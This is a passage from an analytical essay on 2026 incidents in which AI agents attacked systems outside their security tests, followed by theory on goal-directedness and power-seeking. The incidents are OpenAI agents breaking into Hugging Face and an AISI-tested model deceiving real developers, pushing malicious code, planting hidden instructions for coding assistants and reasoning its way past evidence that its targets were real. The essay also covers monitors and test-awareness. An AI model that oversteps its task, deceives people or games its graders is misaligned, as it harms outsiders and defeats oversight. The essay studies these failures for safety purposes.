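After the incident, OpenAI built a new test of how often a model attacks infrastructure outside its ExploitGym task. It ran the test with the short, generic instructions it uses for research models, and again with its production setup. The production setup uses different software to connect the model to its tools, and a longer system prompt (standing instructions) that encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. In preliminary experiments, switching to the production setup could reduce the rate of attacks by a factor of more than 100.

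The result suggests that a model's surroundings have a very large effect on whether it attacks. That is hard to explain by a fixed drive to break out of sandboxes, and easier to explain if the model was pursuing the task and had only weak reasons to avoid forbidden means. The original instructions ruled out other approaches as a rule of scoring, while the production prompt presents the limits as something to respect in their own right.

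OpenAI changed the software and the system prompt together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The prompt may account for nearly all of the change, or the new software may have made some attacks harder to attempt. OpenAI also does not say which model it tested. It stopped running the research model on July 25, so the result may not apply to the model that led the attack.

Even a hundredfold reduction leaves some attacks when there are enough agents. If it applied directly to the 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face, seven would remain. Those seven might never find one another, and the attack could have failed without shared discoveries. But one of them might still find the way out. The total would also return to 700 if OpenAI ran 100 times as many agents.

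OpenAI ran another production safeguard, a model that reviews proposed actions, on records of the attack. The reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in every record tested. This fits what Tang and colleagues found when they used a second copy of a model as the reviewer. It also means the agents attacked in a setting where OpenAI had left out protections it recommends to its customers.

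### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues worked on OpenAI's premises for six days, with more access than outside investigators usually get but on terms set by OpenAI. Their assignment covered June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later, so they did not investigate the training in May or the attack on OpenAI's own systems. Their assignment also excluded how the behavior arose, so OpenAI is the only source for the training evidence.

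The investigators could not run the research model to see how it would behave under other conditions. OpenAI could remove any unpublished information from their report, although they say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note. They also write that their wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

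OpenAI later estimated that the first set of about 285 records covered about 30% of the relevant activity, and supplied about 1,200 more records, some of which overlapped with the first set. To check the larger collection, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace them to their authors. They found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for six others, so the collection covers nearly all the agents that used the board.

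The investigators received most of the records because the agents in them had used the board, so the records include few of the tens of thousands of agents that stayed away. The investigators can describe what the participants did, but they cannot compare the two groups properly to learn what distinguished them. Even the figure of 97 out of 100 covers only agents that had already decided to join.

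The records were too long for three people to read, often millions of tokens (words or parts of words) each. So the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis, though it was one of the two models in the attack. They caught it making errors and adopting the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated, which would make the agents look more goal-directed than they were. They also did not have time to check its labels for the 100 joining agents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* reports that the investigators do not believe the model deceived them but cannot confirm this.

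These limits affect conclusions about the agents' motives more than conclusions about the break-in. The break-in is well established, since Hugging Face detected it independently and the passwords matched. The motives are less certain, because the evidence for them is mainly what the agents wrote and how another model classified it.

### Bad engineering or bad aims

Commentators have disagreed about whether the incident was a failure of engineering or of the agents' aims. Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, blames engineering. He argues that a language model cannot affect anything until someone connects it to tools, and that OpenAI neglected ordinary precautions when it connected them. It should have monitored the sandboxes' network traffic and kept records of the agents' actions where the agents could not alter them. An experienced operations engineer would ask for both precautions,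 whatever the agents were trying to do.

Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios that focusing only on sandboxes is a "losing battle". She argued that if agents have the same motives in six months but much greater skill, they will find holes that today's agents would miss. Events in early July partly support her view, because OpenAI blocked the known routes and agents found another within days. But OpenAI had left the package server in place, with a path to the internet, so the failure of this partial repair is weaker evidence about what a properly isolated sandbox could do.

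Commentators also disagreed about whether to describe the agents in human terms. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described them as three successive "civilizations" in a widely read essay, and Gizmodo's *Podcaster’s Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* reported the reaction. The economist Christian Catalini objected that the agents did not want to escape or to sacrifice themselves. He thought such language hid the real cause, competition that gives companies reason to neglect security. The neuroscientist Anil Seth made a similar complaint and added that people might conclude the agents were conscious and deserved rights. Patel replied that the behavior was impossible to understand without words such as "intention" and "collaboration."

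In *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents*, Goedecke defends describing agents in human terms because it helps predict their behavior. Saying that a chess program is trying to protect its king explains its move better than an account of the numbers it multiplied, and doesn't require believing that the program is conscious. Goedecke also points out that OpenAI would be responsible if its interns had hacked Hugging Face, so describing the agents in human terms does not excuse the company.

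His argument works well for a narrow goal. Someone who assumed the agents were steering toward a passing score could have predicted that they would look for information about the scorer and choose targets that might have it. The argument works less well for his broader claim that agents are like people. In a group of 1,200 people who knew they were doing something forbidden, someone would probably have told an outsider, but none of the agents did.

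Describing the agents as pursuing goals is also compatible with Haldar's criticism. A shared package server gave the agents the access they needed, and their pursuit of a score explains much of how they used that access. Either an effective barrier or a stronger tendency to stop at the limits of the task could have prevented the break-in. OpenAI has since removed the package server from its testing environment and is expanding its training against unauthorized access.

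## The UK AI Security Institute's tests of July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, also had an incident in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, so they did not need a flaw in a package server to get online. Its evaluation was also much smaller, with 122 runs compared with the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. If dangerous behavior depended mainly on the number of agents, a test this small should have been uneventful.

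### The design and the counts

The evaluation used seven models to compare an older simulated network with a new one, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In each run, an agent had to break into the simulated network and retrieve a flag, as in ExploitGym. AISI allowed internet access so agents could download tools. Like OpenAI, it switched off the filters against dangerous cyber activity to measure the models' full abilities.

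On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a public software project. They stopped every run within an hour of the alert and reviewed all 122. They found 19 actions, spread across ten runs, that went beyond the limits of the test. Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs included such actions.

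| Model | Runs | Affected runs | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |

The intervals are wide even assuming the runs were independent. If Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had been equally prone to misbehave, chance would have produced a split this uneven about 2% of the time. The other five models averaged fewer than nine runs each. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would have no incidents in nine runs about 8% of the time.

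However, the runs were not independent. Chaos Labs' *When Cyber Agents Go Off-Script* reports that one Mythos 5 agent exposed an access token for GitHub, the code-sharing site. Agents in other runs found the token, took over the account and used a shared project as a message board, much as OpenAI's agents had used the package server. GPT-5.6 Sol's only affected run involved the same token, and using it was one of the model's two unsanctioned actions, according to OpenAI's account in Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky*.

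Suppose, as an invented example, that four of the nine Mythos 5 runs went wrong only because of what another agent had left behind. That would leave five independent cases against the other model's one, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The July runs alone are therefore weak evidence that the two models differ.

### The attack on a public project

The most serious run lasted about 34 hours. A Mythos 5 agent that could not get into the simulated network searched GitHub for words from the exercise's fictional setting. It found a developer's project that matched by coincidence, and activity there led it to a second developer whose e-mail address contained another matching term. The agent treated both developers as part of the exercise, though neither was involved.

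The agent then attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that the real target is expected to install. It proposed a bug fix containing malicious code and used a second account it had created to vouch for the fix. It also e-mailed both developers under invented names and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistants they might be using.

Another GitHub user warned publicly that the code was malware. The agent denied this and posted from its second account that it had checked the code and found nothing wrong. Willison (2026) reproduces a summary of the agent's reasoning, in which it planned to delay that post "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". The developer who maintains the project rejected the change.

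A suspicious user ran some of the agent's code in a sealed container. The agent briefly controlled the container and searched it for passwords but found none. AISI found no resulting harm, though it wrote that several cases had come close to causing harm.

The number of agents explains little of this. If only one run in 10,000 would act against outsiders, the chance of seeing at least one such run in 122 would be about 1%, and AISI saw ten. But each run was itself a long search. The records contain 212,840 messages, more than 1,700 per run, so an agent had time to try and discard many ideas.

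The actions also clustered. AISI wrote that they came mainly from one sustained line of activity. That may overstate the clustering, since a reader's summary of the technical report, posted under Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, counts seven of the 19 actions in the most serious run. But even seven is far too many for unconnected accidents. If 17 actions fell at random across 43 runs, the chance of any run receiving seven or more would be less than 1 in 100,000.

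The seven actions all served the same plan. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's follow-up report, includes the agent's working notes with identifying details removed. After GitHub suspended the first two accounts the agent opened, the agent worked out the likely reason and opened a third that lasted. The notes also rank its next steps. If the developer ignored a bug report containing hidden instructions, the agent would propose a code change instead. Slammer did not work out what had gone wrong or try another method when a router blocked its packets. The agent behaved more as if it were after something specific, although it was looking in the wrong place.

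### AISI's explanations

AISI explains the deception mainly as a by-product of the agent's persistence in trying to complete its assigned task. Nobody told the agent to deceive anyone, but its persistence came partly from its standing instructions, which included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work" and a direction to try different methods.

Some runs also contained a mistake that made the task look impossible. According to the reader's summary, the harder network sometimes came with instructions meant for the older one, and those instructions marked the intended entry point as off limits. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules, as OpenAI concluded about its own agents. But it adds that some agents misbehaved even with the correct instructions.

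Those runs show that the agents could misbehave without a faulty prompt. The agents may still have been stuck, because a route can be open but too hard. According to the same summary, Mythos 5 did not capture the flag in any run in which it misbehaved. As with OpenAI's agents, comparing runs hour by hour would help show whether being stuck changed what the agents tried.

Open internet access is the simplest explanation, and the attack could not have happened without it. But 34 of the 43 Mythos 5 runs also had open access, and AISI found no unsanctioned action by the agents in them. Willison found the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the access and the disabled filters. AISI accepts part of the blame, writing that it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough.

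AISI's last explanation is that it never explicitly prohibited what the agents did. The prompt listed which networks were in and out of scope, but it did not say how agents could use the internet or rule out social engineering. After reading the prompt, the security expert Bruce Schneier concluded that the models had found loopholes in the rules without breaking them, like a genie that grants a wish too literally.

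When an agent's record grows too long for the model to read at once, software has the model summarize its work and continue from the summary. In an experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before the agent proposed its malicious change, edited it, and let Mythos 5 continue from it with simulated tools that could not affect anyone. Their edits clarified up to 16 points, including that the developers were real people, that they were outside the authorized targets, and that nothing in the exercise used their software.

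With all 16 clarifications in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 trials. When the researchers added a section ordering it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25. This drop supports the genie comparison. But Mythos 5 had already ignored a plain statement that the developers were out of scope, and in three trials it continued despite an order that left no loophole.

### Whether the agent took its targets to be real

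AISI could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent wrote that the year probably was 2026 and that GitHub was "genuinely real". The agent still treated the developers as part of the exercise. This is compatible with believing that GitHub was real, since the organizers could plant fake accounts on a real website, so it matters how good the agent's reasons were.

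Järviniemi and colleagues asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real and sorted its bad arguments into types. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a project file meant for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was a planted AI, but many human programmers have such a file. It also argued that the maintainer could not be a stranger because a responsible exercise would never require an attack on one. This assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which is the point in question.

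All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, and therefore supported continuing the attack. They became more common as the attack went on, although another model that reviewed the new evidence judged in 18 of 25 trials that it suggested the maintainer was real. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and think the motive was probably to complete the task.

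An agent that only lacked information should sometimes err toward caution. Mythos 5's errors all removed an obstacle to its plan, so they look like part of the same steering toward a goal as its choice of accounts and messages. Training could have produced this pattern by rewarding reasoning that ended in a completed task, without the model explicitly intending to deceive itself. The researchers suggest this cause but had too little information about the training to test it.

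When the researchers paused the model and asked directly, it often said that the attack would harm a real person, but it attacked when they let it resume. This inconsistency resembles the gap that Tang and colleagues measured. An agent that mistakes strangers for props arguably has a bad model of the world, and in this case that made it more dangerous to them.

Much of this account relies on what the model wrote about itself, and AISI was investigating its own test. In August, AISI said it intended to have METR do an independent review. Järviniemi and colleagues wrote in their follow-up that they were still sharing records with METR, which had not published a review by early December 2026.

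### Differences between models under equal conditions

The follow-up provides much better evidence than the July runs of how models differ. The researchers wrote 100 simulated security exercises, each naming an authorized target and beginning with notes about earlier failed attempts. They tested eight models on these exercises and recorded how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

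| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
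| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Mythos 5 attacked outsiders about nine times as often as GPT-5.6 Sol, and in July its share of affected runs was about seven times GPT-5.6 Sol's. These similar ratios make it less likely that the July difference was due to chance.

The two zeros in the table probably have different causes. Opus 5.5 mostly wrote that an attack would be out of scope or harmful, while GPT-5.5 mostly wrote that it would not work. If GPT-5.5 became more skilled without any other change, its rate might rise.

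Newer Anthropic models did far better than Mythos 5, but they also wrote much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as people intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. The newer models may have behaved well partly because they suspected they were being tested. GPT-6 Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly wrote that its tool results were fabricated. Opus 4.8 might have attacked more often if it had not run out of room in 153 of its 200 runs.

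Despite these doubts, the range from 0% to 60% is hard to explain by breadth, speed or access, which were much the same for every model. Melanie Mitchell said in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," but AISI asked all eight models to hack, and most of them usually left outsiders alone. Even Mythos 5.1's rate of 0.3%, which is based on one run in 300, would mean about 30 attempts in 10,000 such runs.

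### Misconfigured tests at other companies

Anthropic and Meta disclosed that summer that models had attacked outside systems during security tests, after errors in the test setup gave the models internet access. Meta's model exploited a flaw at another company, Scientific American reported. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents, involving six runs, and later added a fourth, from January. In all four, the model had been told in its prompt that it had no internet access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target.

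In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that interpretation in September, after finding that Mythos 5 had disregarded strong evidence that the internet was real. Anthropic still believes, very likely correctly, that proper isolation would have prevented all of the incidents. But the misconfigured network that let a model reach a stranger's server does not explain what the model did after seeing signs that the server was real.

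Anthropic's models responded to those signs in different ways. An internal research model stopped its attack once it realized its targets were real, but it continued in most reruns. Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company and assumed it had permission, but it attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that it didn't have permission. Mythos 5 stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI's case is a further problem for the explanation, because the internet access was deliberate and some of the agents had correct instructions.

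Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that the incidents had a lack of monitoring in common. Live monitoring might well have stopped them, and Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behavior. But a monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it also accepted the model's argument that everything was simulated.

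## Whether broad search already counts as goal-directed

AISI's most persistent agent kept finding new ways to pursue its task, and most people would say it had a goal. Someone could say the same of the fuzzer AFL, which altered a text file for six hours until it had a valid image. Every search needs a test for choosing which candidates to keep, and that test can be called a goal. On this view, every search has a goal, so the argument over whether goal-directedness or broad search makes a system dangerous is only about words.

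The objection is right that a test usually amounts to a supplied aim, which for AFL was to reach new code. But calling the test a goal doesn't help predict what AFL will do when somebody disconnects it from the program it is testing, and people concerned about safety talk about goals in order to make predictions of that kind.

### Definitions and counterexamples

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Deep Blue fits because its evaluation function was part of its program. The circuit in Layzell's laboratory that turned into a radio does not, because the searching and scoring took place outside it. So the definition is based on search but excludes some things that search produces. It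 is also hard to apply to people, who plainly pursue goals even though nobody can point to where a brain stores its objective.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argues in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018) that a system can search without being goal-directed. His counterexample is a program that searches its possible actions for one whose name begins with the letter A. A commenter replied that this works only because the program tests the actions' names rather than what they do. That seems right, but defining goal-directedness as search would then require a general rule for which tests count, and Shah wrote that he didn't know of one.

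Shah's own criterion for goal-directedness is how a system behaves in new situations. Suppose two programs play tic-tac-toe perfectly, one by working out the best move from the rules each time and the other by looking it up in a prepared table. If the rules change so that three in a row loses, the first program still plays perfectly, but the second keeps making moves that build rows of three and loses to almost anyone, so only the first seems to have been trying to win.

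By this criterion, a fuzzer is goal-directed with respect to some obstacles but not others. If the developers of an image reader add a new check, AFL will search for inputs that pass it, as it did with the old checks, but if they take the reader offline, AFL won't search for another copy. Whether broad search counts as goal-directed therefore depends on the outcome and the obstacle, even for a single program. Once someone specifies both, the answer can be tested, so the dispute is not just about words.

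### Formal measures

A system can look like an agent, which pursues a goal, or like a device, which simply reacts to its inputs. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between these descriptions into a calculation. A device description is a list of responses: in situation X, do Y. An agent description is a goal, plus the assumption that the system usually takes the best step toward it. Each description gives some probability to the actions an observer has seen. If the observer starts with even odds, Bayes' rule gives

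P(agent | actions) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device),

where M_agent is the probability of those actions averaged over all the goals under consideration, and M_device is the same average over devices.

The researchers tried this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four colored balloons. A device could react only to the square in front of it and its own last move, which allows more than 10^14 devices. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to a balloon, the agent descriptions gave its path about 940 times the probability that the device descriptions did. When it only turned at each wall it met, the device descriptions gave its path more than ten million times the probability that the agent descriptions did. A triangle that headed for one balloon and then switched to another looked like an agent only if the calculation allowed for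 changing goals.

An observer using this method would classify Slammer as a device, because a short formula predicts where it sends every packet. The observer would probably classify AlphaGo's move-choosing network as an agent, even though it can play go well without looking ahead, because "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its millions of weights. The tic-tac-toe table might also look like an agent as long as the rules stayed the same, so watching a system in familiar conditions can't replace Shah's test of changing the rules.

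MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a score instead of a choice between two labels. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a given goal than by guessing at random. For a single choice among k options, the score is the average of

ln q(choice) − ln(1/k),

where q(choice) is the probability that the goal-based prediction gave to the option the system took. The prediction can assume any level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, and the measure uses whichever level predicts best.

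Their example is a mouse with cheese either to its left or to its right. Suppose that it goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best goal-based prediction gives an 80% chance to the cheese side, and a random guess gives 50% to each. The score is

0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that flips a coin scores 0. A mouse that runs away from the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19, the same as one that goes to it 80% of the time, because both are equally predictable.

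MacDermott and colleagues also tested agents in a small grid world with a target area. As they enlarged the target, a perfect agent's goal-directedness score fell, because more of the possible routes ended there anyway. Success at an easy task is therefore weak evidence of a goal. For a similar reason, Slammer would score about zero for seeking vulnerable machines, however many it infected, because it chose addresses without regard to where those machines were.

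The objection that every search has a goal has a mathematical version. Any system that always responds to the same situation in the same way gets the maximum score for goal-directedness if we define its goal as taking exactly the actions it takes. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by defining a system's goal in terms of something other than its actions, such as where the mouse ends up, but they acknowledge that the score depends heavily on that choice. Calculating the score also requires running other possible behaviors in the same environment, so the records of the Hugging Face break-in alone would not be enough.

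Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measure of this kind can be objective. A mouse that goes to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. All three goals fit its behavior so far. When Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse, each mouse's best move may depend on what the other will do, and the calculation soon becomes unmanageable.

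The problem of several agents is serious for scoring the agents at Hugging Face, because they constantly read and answered one another's messages. The ambiguity about cheese matters less for safety, because people usually know which outcome they fear. A company can test whether an agent will try to regain lost access without first settling whether it wants one password or passwords in general. Rajcic and Søgaard themselves recommend watching agents in realistic simulations under varying constraints. AISI did something similar when it edited Mythos 5's notes and let the model continue with simulated tools.

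They also doubt that researchers can find goals by looking inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This casts doubt on the idea that a goal always looks the same inside different networks, but it may be easier to find a goal by reading a single network's activity while it runs.

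*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did that with GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model. The model had to find its way through mazes given as text. The researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the maze, including the positions of the model and its goal, from the model's internal activity. The reconstruction got roughly 70% of the squares right. On average, 57.9% of the model's wrong moves would have been right in the reconstructed maze.

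A measure based only on behavior would count those moves against the model, but they look like those of a system steering toward its goal with an inaccurate map. Something similar may have happened when Mythos 5 pursued two strangers because it mistook them for part of its exercise. However, a maze offers only four directions and often more than one is right, so some of the 57.9% must be coincidence. The real maze also predicted the model's moves slightly better overall than the reconstructed one, 87% against 82.5%. Altering the model's internal activity one layer at a time did not change its moves, so the researchers have not shown that the map guides the model. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* (2026) also proposes interventions as the way to distinguish systems that store a goal from those that only appear to have one.

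### Whether lasting danger takes a goal

Three positions remain on what makes a system dangerous, and they differ on more than definitions. The first is that only goal-directed systems can do lasting harm.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo breaks goal-directedness into six abilities, each a matter of degree. A highly goal-directed system takes into account that it is part of the world, considers long plans, and chooses among them by their results, including distant ones. It also sticks to a single plan and adapts it when circumstances change. Ngo thinks a machine will seek power as a means to other goals only if those goals are large enough for power to help and the machine pursues them even to extreme outcomes. He doesn't expect the six abilities to follow automatically from intelligence. A system might answer questions that no human can and still lack most of them.

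Ngo also applies his account to groups, which can be more goal-directed than their members. The group account fits the agents at Hugging Face, where if one agent ran out of budget, another could continue from its notes.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes a stronger claim in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023). AI systems at the time were bad at long projects and didn't seem to want much, and Soares thought these were more or less the same fact. He says a system "wants" an outcome, in a purely behavioral sense, if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles. He calls the link between this kind of wanting and completing long projects almost tautological, because long projects are full of surprises and anything that completes them has to keep getting back on course.

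Events have mostly supported his view. Models have become far better at long tasks, and the agents of July 2026 repeatedly found new routes to the same end. But a model can want things in this sense and still be obedient. It can work around every obstacle in a long job because someone asked it to, and drop the job as soon as they ask for something else. It can also treat some obstacles as limits, even when it has the skill to get around them. In AISI's follow-up tests, Mythos 5 often attacked outsiders, while the newer Opus 5.5 never did.

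The first position is strongest for the largest-scale danger, which is harm that continues while defenders respond to it. Such harm requires some process that finds new routes as defenders close the old ones, but it is less obvious that this process has to involve planning.

### Optimization without an agent

The second position is that optimization is enough to be dangerous, whether or not an agent does it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "outcome pump" is an imaginary time machine that repeatedly resets the world until some chosen condition holds. Someone who uses it to get their mother out of a burning building might end up with a history in which the building explodes and throws her out. The machine is extremely dangerous even though it has no plan or model of the world, only a test and unlimited retries.

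Each try in a real search takes time and computation. Suppose an outcome depends on 100 yes-or-no choices, all of which must be right. A blind search succeeds on average once in 2^100 tries, or about 10^30, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion tries a second. A searcher that gets each choice right 90% of the time succeeds on average once in 1/0.9^100 tries, or about 38,000. Optimization may be enough in principle, but a practical search for anything this specific needs good guesses or a way to keep partial successes, and neither requires the searcher to have aims of its own.

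Evolution keeps partial successes, and it shows that harm can last without a planner. Viruses can keep evolving around immunity and drugs for years as doctors respond. Shah points out that a person who understands natural selection can predict much more than one who only assumes that evolution maximizes reproduction, such as how long a change is likely to take. The word "goal-directed" could be stretched to cover a virus population, since it changes route when blocked, but knowing the mutation rate helps more against an evolving threat than asking what the virus "wants".

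The essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (2022), by the blogger Veedrac, applies the second position to language models. Its imaginary model only predicts text, has no wants or memory, and does the equivalent of perhaps ten seconds of human thought per run. A user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model recommends buying them online. The user then asks for a better way, and the model writes a short program that prompts the model for a list of ideas, prompts it for code to carry out each one, and runs the code.

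The user in the story doesn't run the program. Veedrac imagines that if he did, some of the code might improve the program itself, for example by giving later runs a record of what earlier ones had done. The runs could then work together as an agent. This would happen without the model planning it, because the model was good at answering questions and a program that keeps working on the problem is a good answer.

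The story is fictional, and a lot has to go right for the program to get that far. A commenter on *optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* objected that optimization power and agency are not independent under any reasonable definition of either. Veedrac partly agrees, writing that the structure would likely have to become an agent before it could threaten humanity's existence. On the largest dangers, then, this position is close to the first, but the two differ about where to look for trouble. Someone who checks the text model for hidden goals will find none, because the agent appears only when a person runs what the model wrote. Companies now routinely connect models to loops and tools, so their products include the step that Veedrac's user declined to take.

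### Power and the distribution of options

The third position is that a system's tendency to gain power comes from how its options are distributed, even if it pursues its goal badly. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) prove a theorem to this effect in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*.

The video game Pac-Man provides an illustration. If the player goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get either a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death is worth the most in two of them and a fruit in the other four, so a player who picks the most valuable outcome survives in four of the six cases, even though survival has no value of its own.

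To state the theorem, let θ be the setting that determines what a chooser aims at, such as the three values above. Let A be one set of outcomes (here, death) and B another, usually larger, set (here, the two fruits). The theorem assumes that there are n ways of rearranging θ that meet three conditions:

1. Whenever a setting makes the chooser more likely to end up in A than in B, each of the n rearrangements reverses this.
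2. Every rearranged setting is one that the chooser could have.
3. Two different rearrangements never lead to the same setting, even if they start from different ones.

A chooser that meets these conditions is "retargetable" from A to B. The theorem is that, among all rearrangements of any setting, at least n times as many favor B as favor A. The proof matches each setting that favors A with n settings that favor B, and no setting that favors B is matched twice. In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 because we can swap the value of death with the value of either the cherry or the apple.

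The conditions require only that the chooser's choice shift in the right way when the values change, so the theorem covers even some very poor choosers. A count over the six settings illustrates this.

| How the player chooses | Favor survival | Favor death | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| The most valuable outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| The least valuable outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Any outcome, at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
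| The better of two random draws | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Any outcome worth at least 3, at random | 2 | 0 | 4 |

Taking the better of two random draws is about the smallest search possible, and it already favors survival under most settings. Turner and Tadepalli prove that this holds for any number of draws. Their caption also gives two-thirds for the chooser in the last row, but their figures show it favoring survival in only two cases and tied in four, which still satisfies the theorem.

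Picking an outcome at random is different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. They also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player explores rooms full of traps. Far more situations are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most goals give the player a reason to leave. But DQN, an early learning program, never learned to leave, whatever the goal. The number of options can affect a system's behavior only if the system can reach them. This partly supports the skeptics, because the tendency to seek more options depends on competence, though not on any particular aim.

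The theorem also counts settings without weighting them by how likely they are. People don't choose goals for AI systems by shuffling values, and a company that trains a model to stay within limits is trying to produce one of the unusual settings. The count also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. If we treat the cherry and the apple as a single outcome, "fruit", there is one way to live and one way to die, and the tendency disappears. Turner and Tadepalli write that their results don't prove people will build AI systems that seek power over the world.

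Still, the theorem helps explain why the agents at Hugging Face collected every password they could find, even when they had no clear account of how a password would help. A password gives an agent more options, which are useful for most things it might try next.

### Training as a search for behavior

A search can also produce a goal-directed system, even if the search itself has no plan. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Like evolutionary search, this keeps whatever scored well, but the result may be a system that makes and revises plans. Hubinger and colleagues warned that the objective such a system learns could differ from the one people used to train it.

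A model that tries to help its users and a model that tries to please its grader will behave alike as long as the grader rewards helpfulness, just as the two tic-tac-toe programs did under the normal rules, so their scores may not differ. Turner and Tadepalli note that training on rewards changes a model's behavior but doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue reward in new situations.

Distinguishing the two kinds of model requires a case where the grader favors one action and users want another. If a model chose the action its grader favors, that would be good evidence of a learned goal, because skill alone doesn't explain the choice. The rise in probing during OpenAI's training is weaker evidence, since growing skill could explain some of it.

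One hypothesis is that, for the same total amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

As a simplified example of why this could happen, suppose there is enough computing power to reward 1,000 attempts. If all the attempts take place in one environment, a trick that works only there can earn all 1,000 rewards, as many as a general strategy of working out what the grader rewards. If the attempts are spread over 100 environments, each local trick can earn about ten rewards, while the general strategy can still earn 1,000. Helping the user is also a general strategy, so variety gives reward-seeking an advantage over helping only when the grader rewards something other than help.

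To test this hypothesis directly, researchers could train some copies of a model on a few environments and others on many, using the same amount of compute for each, and then compare how often each copy did what its grader rewarded when its users wanted something else.
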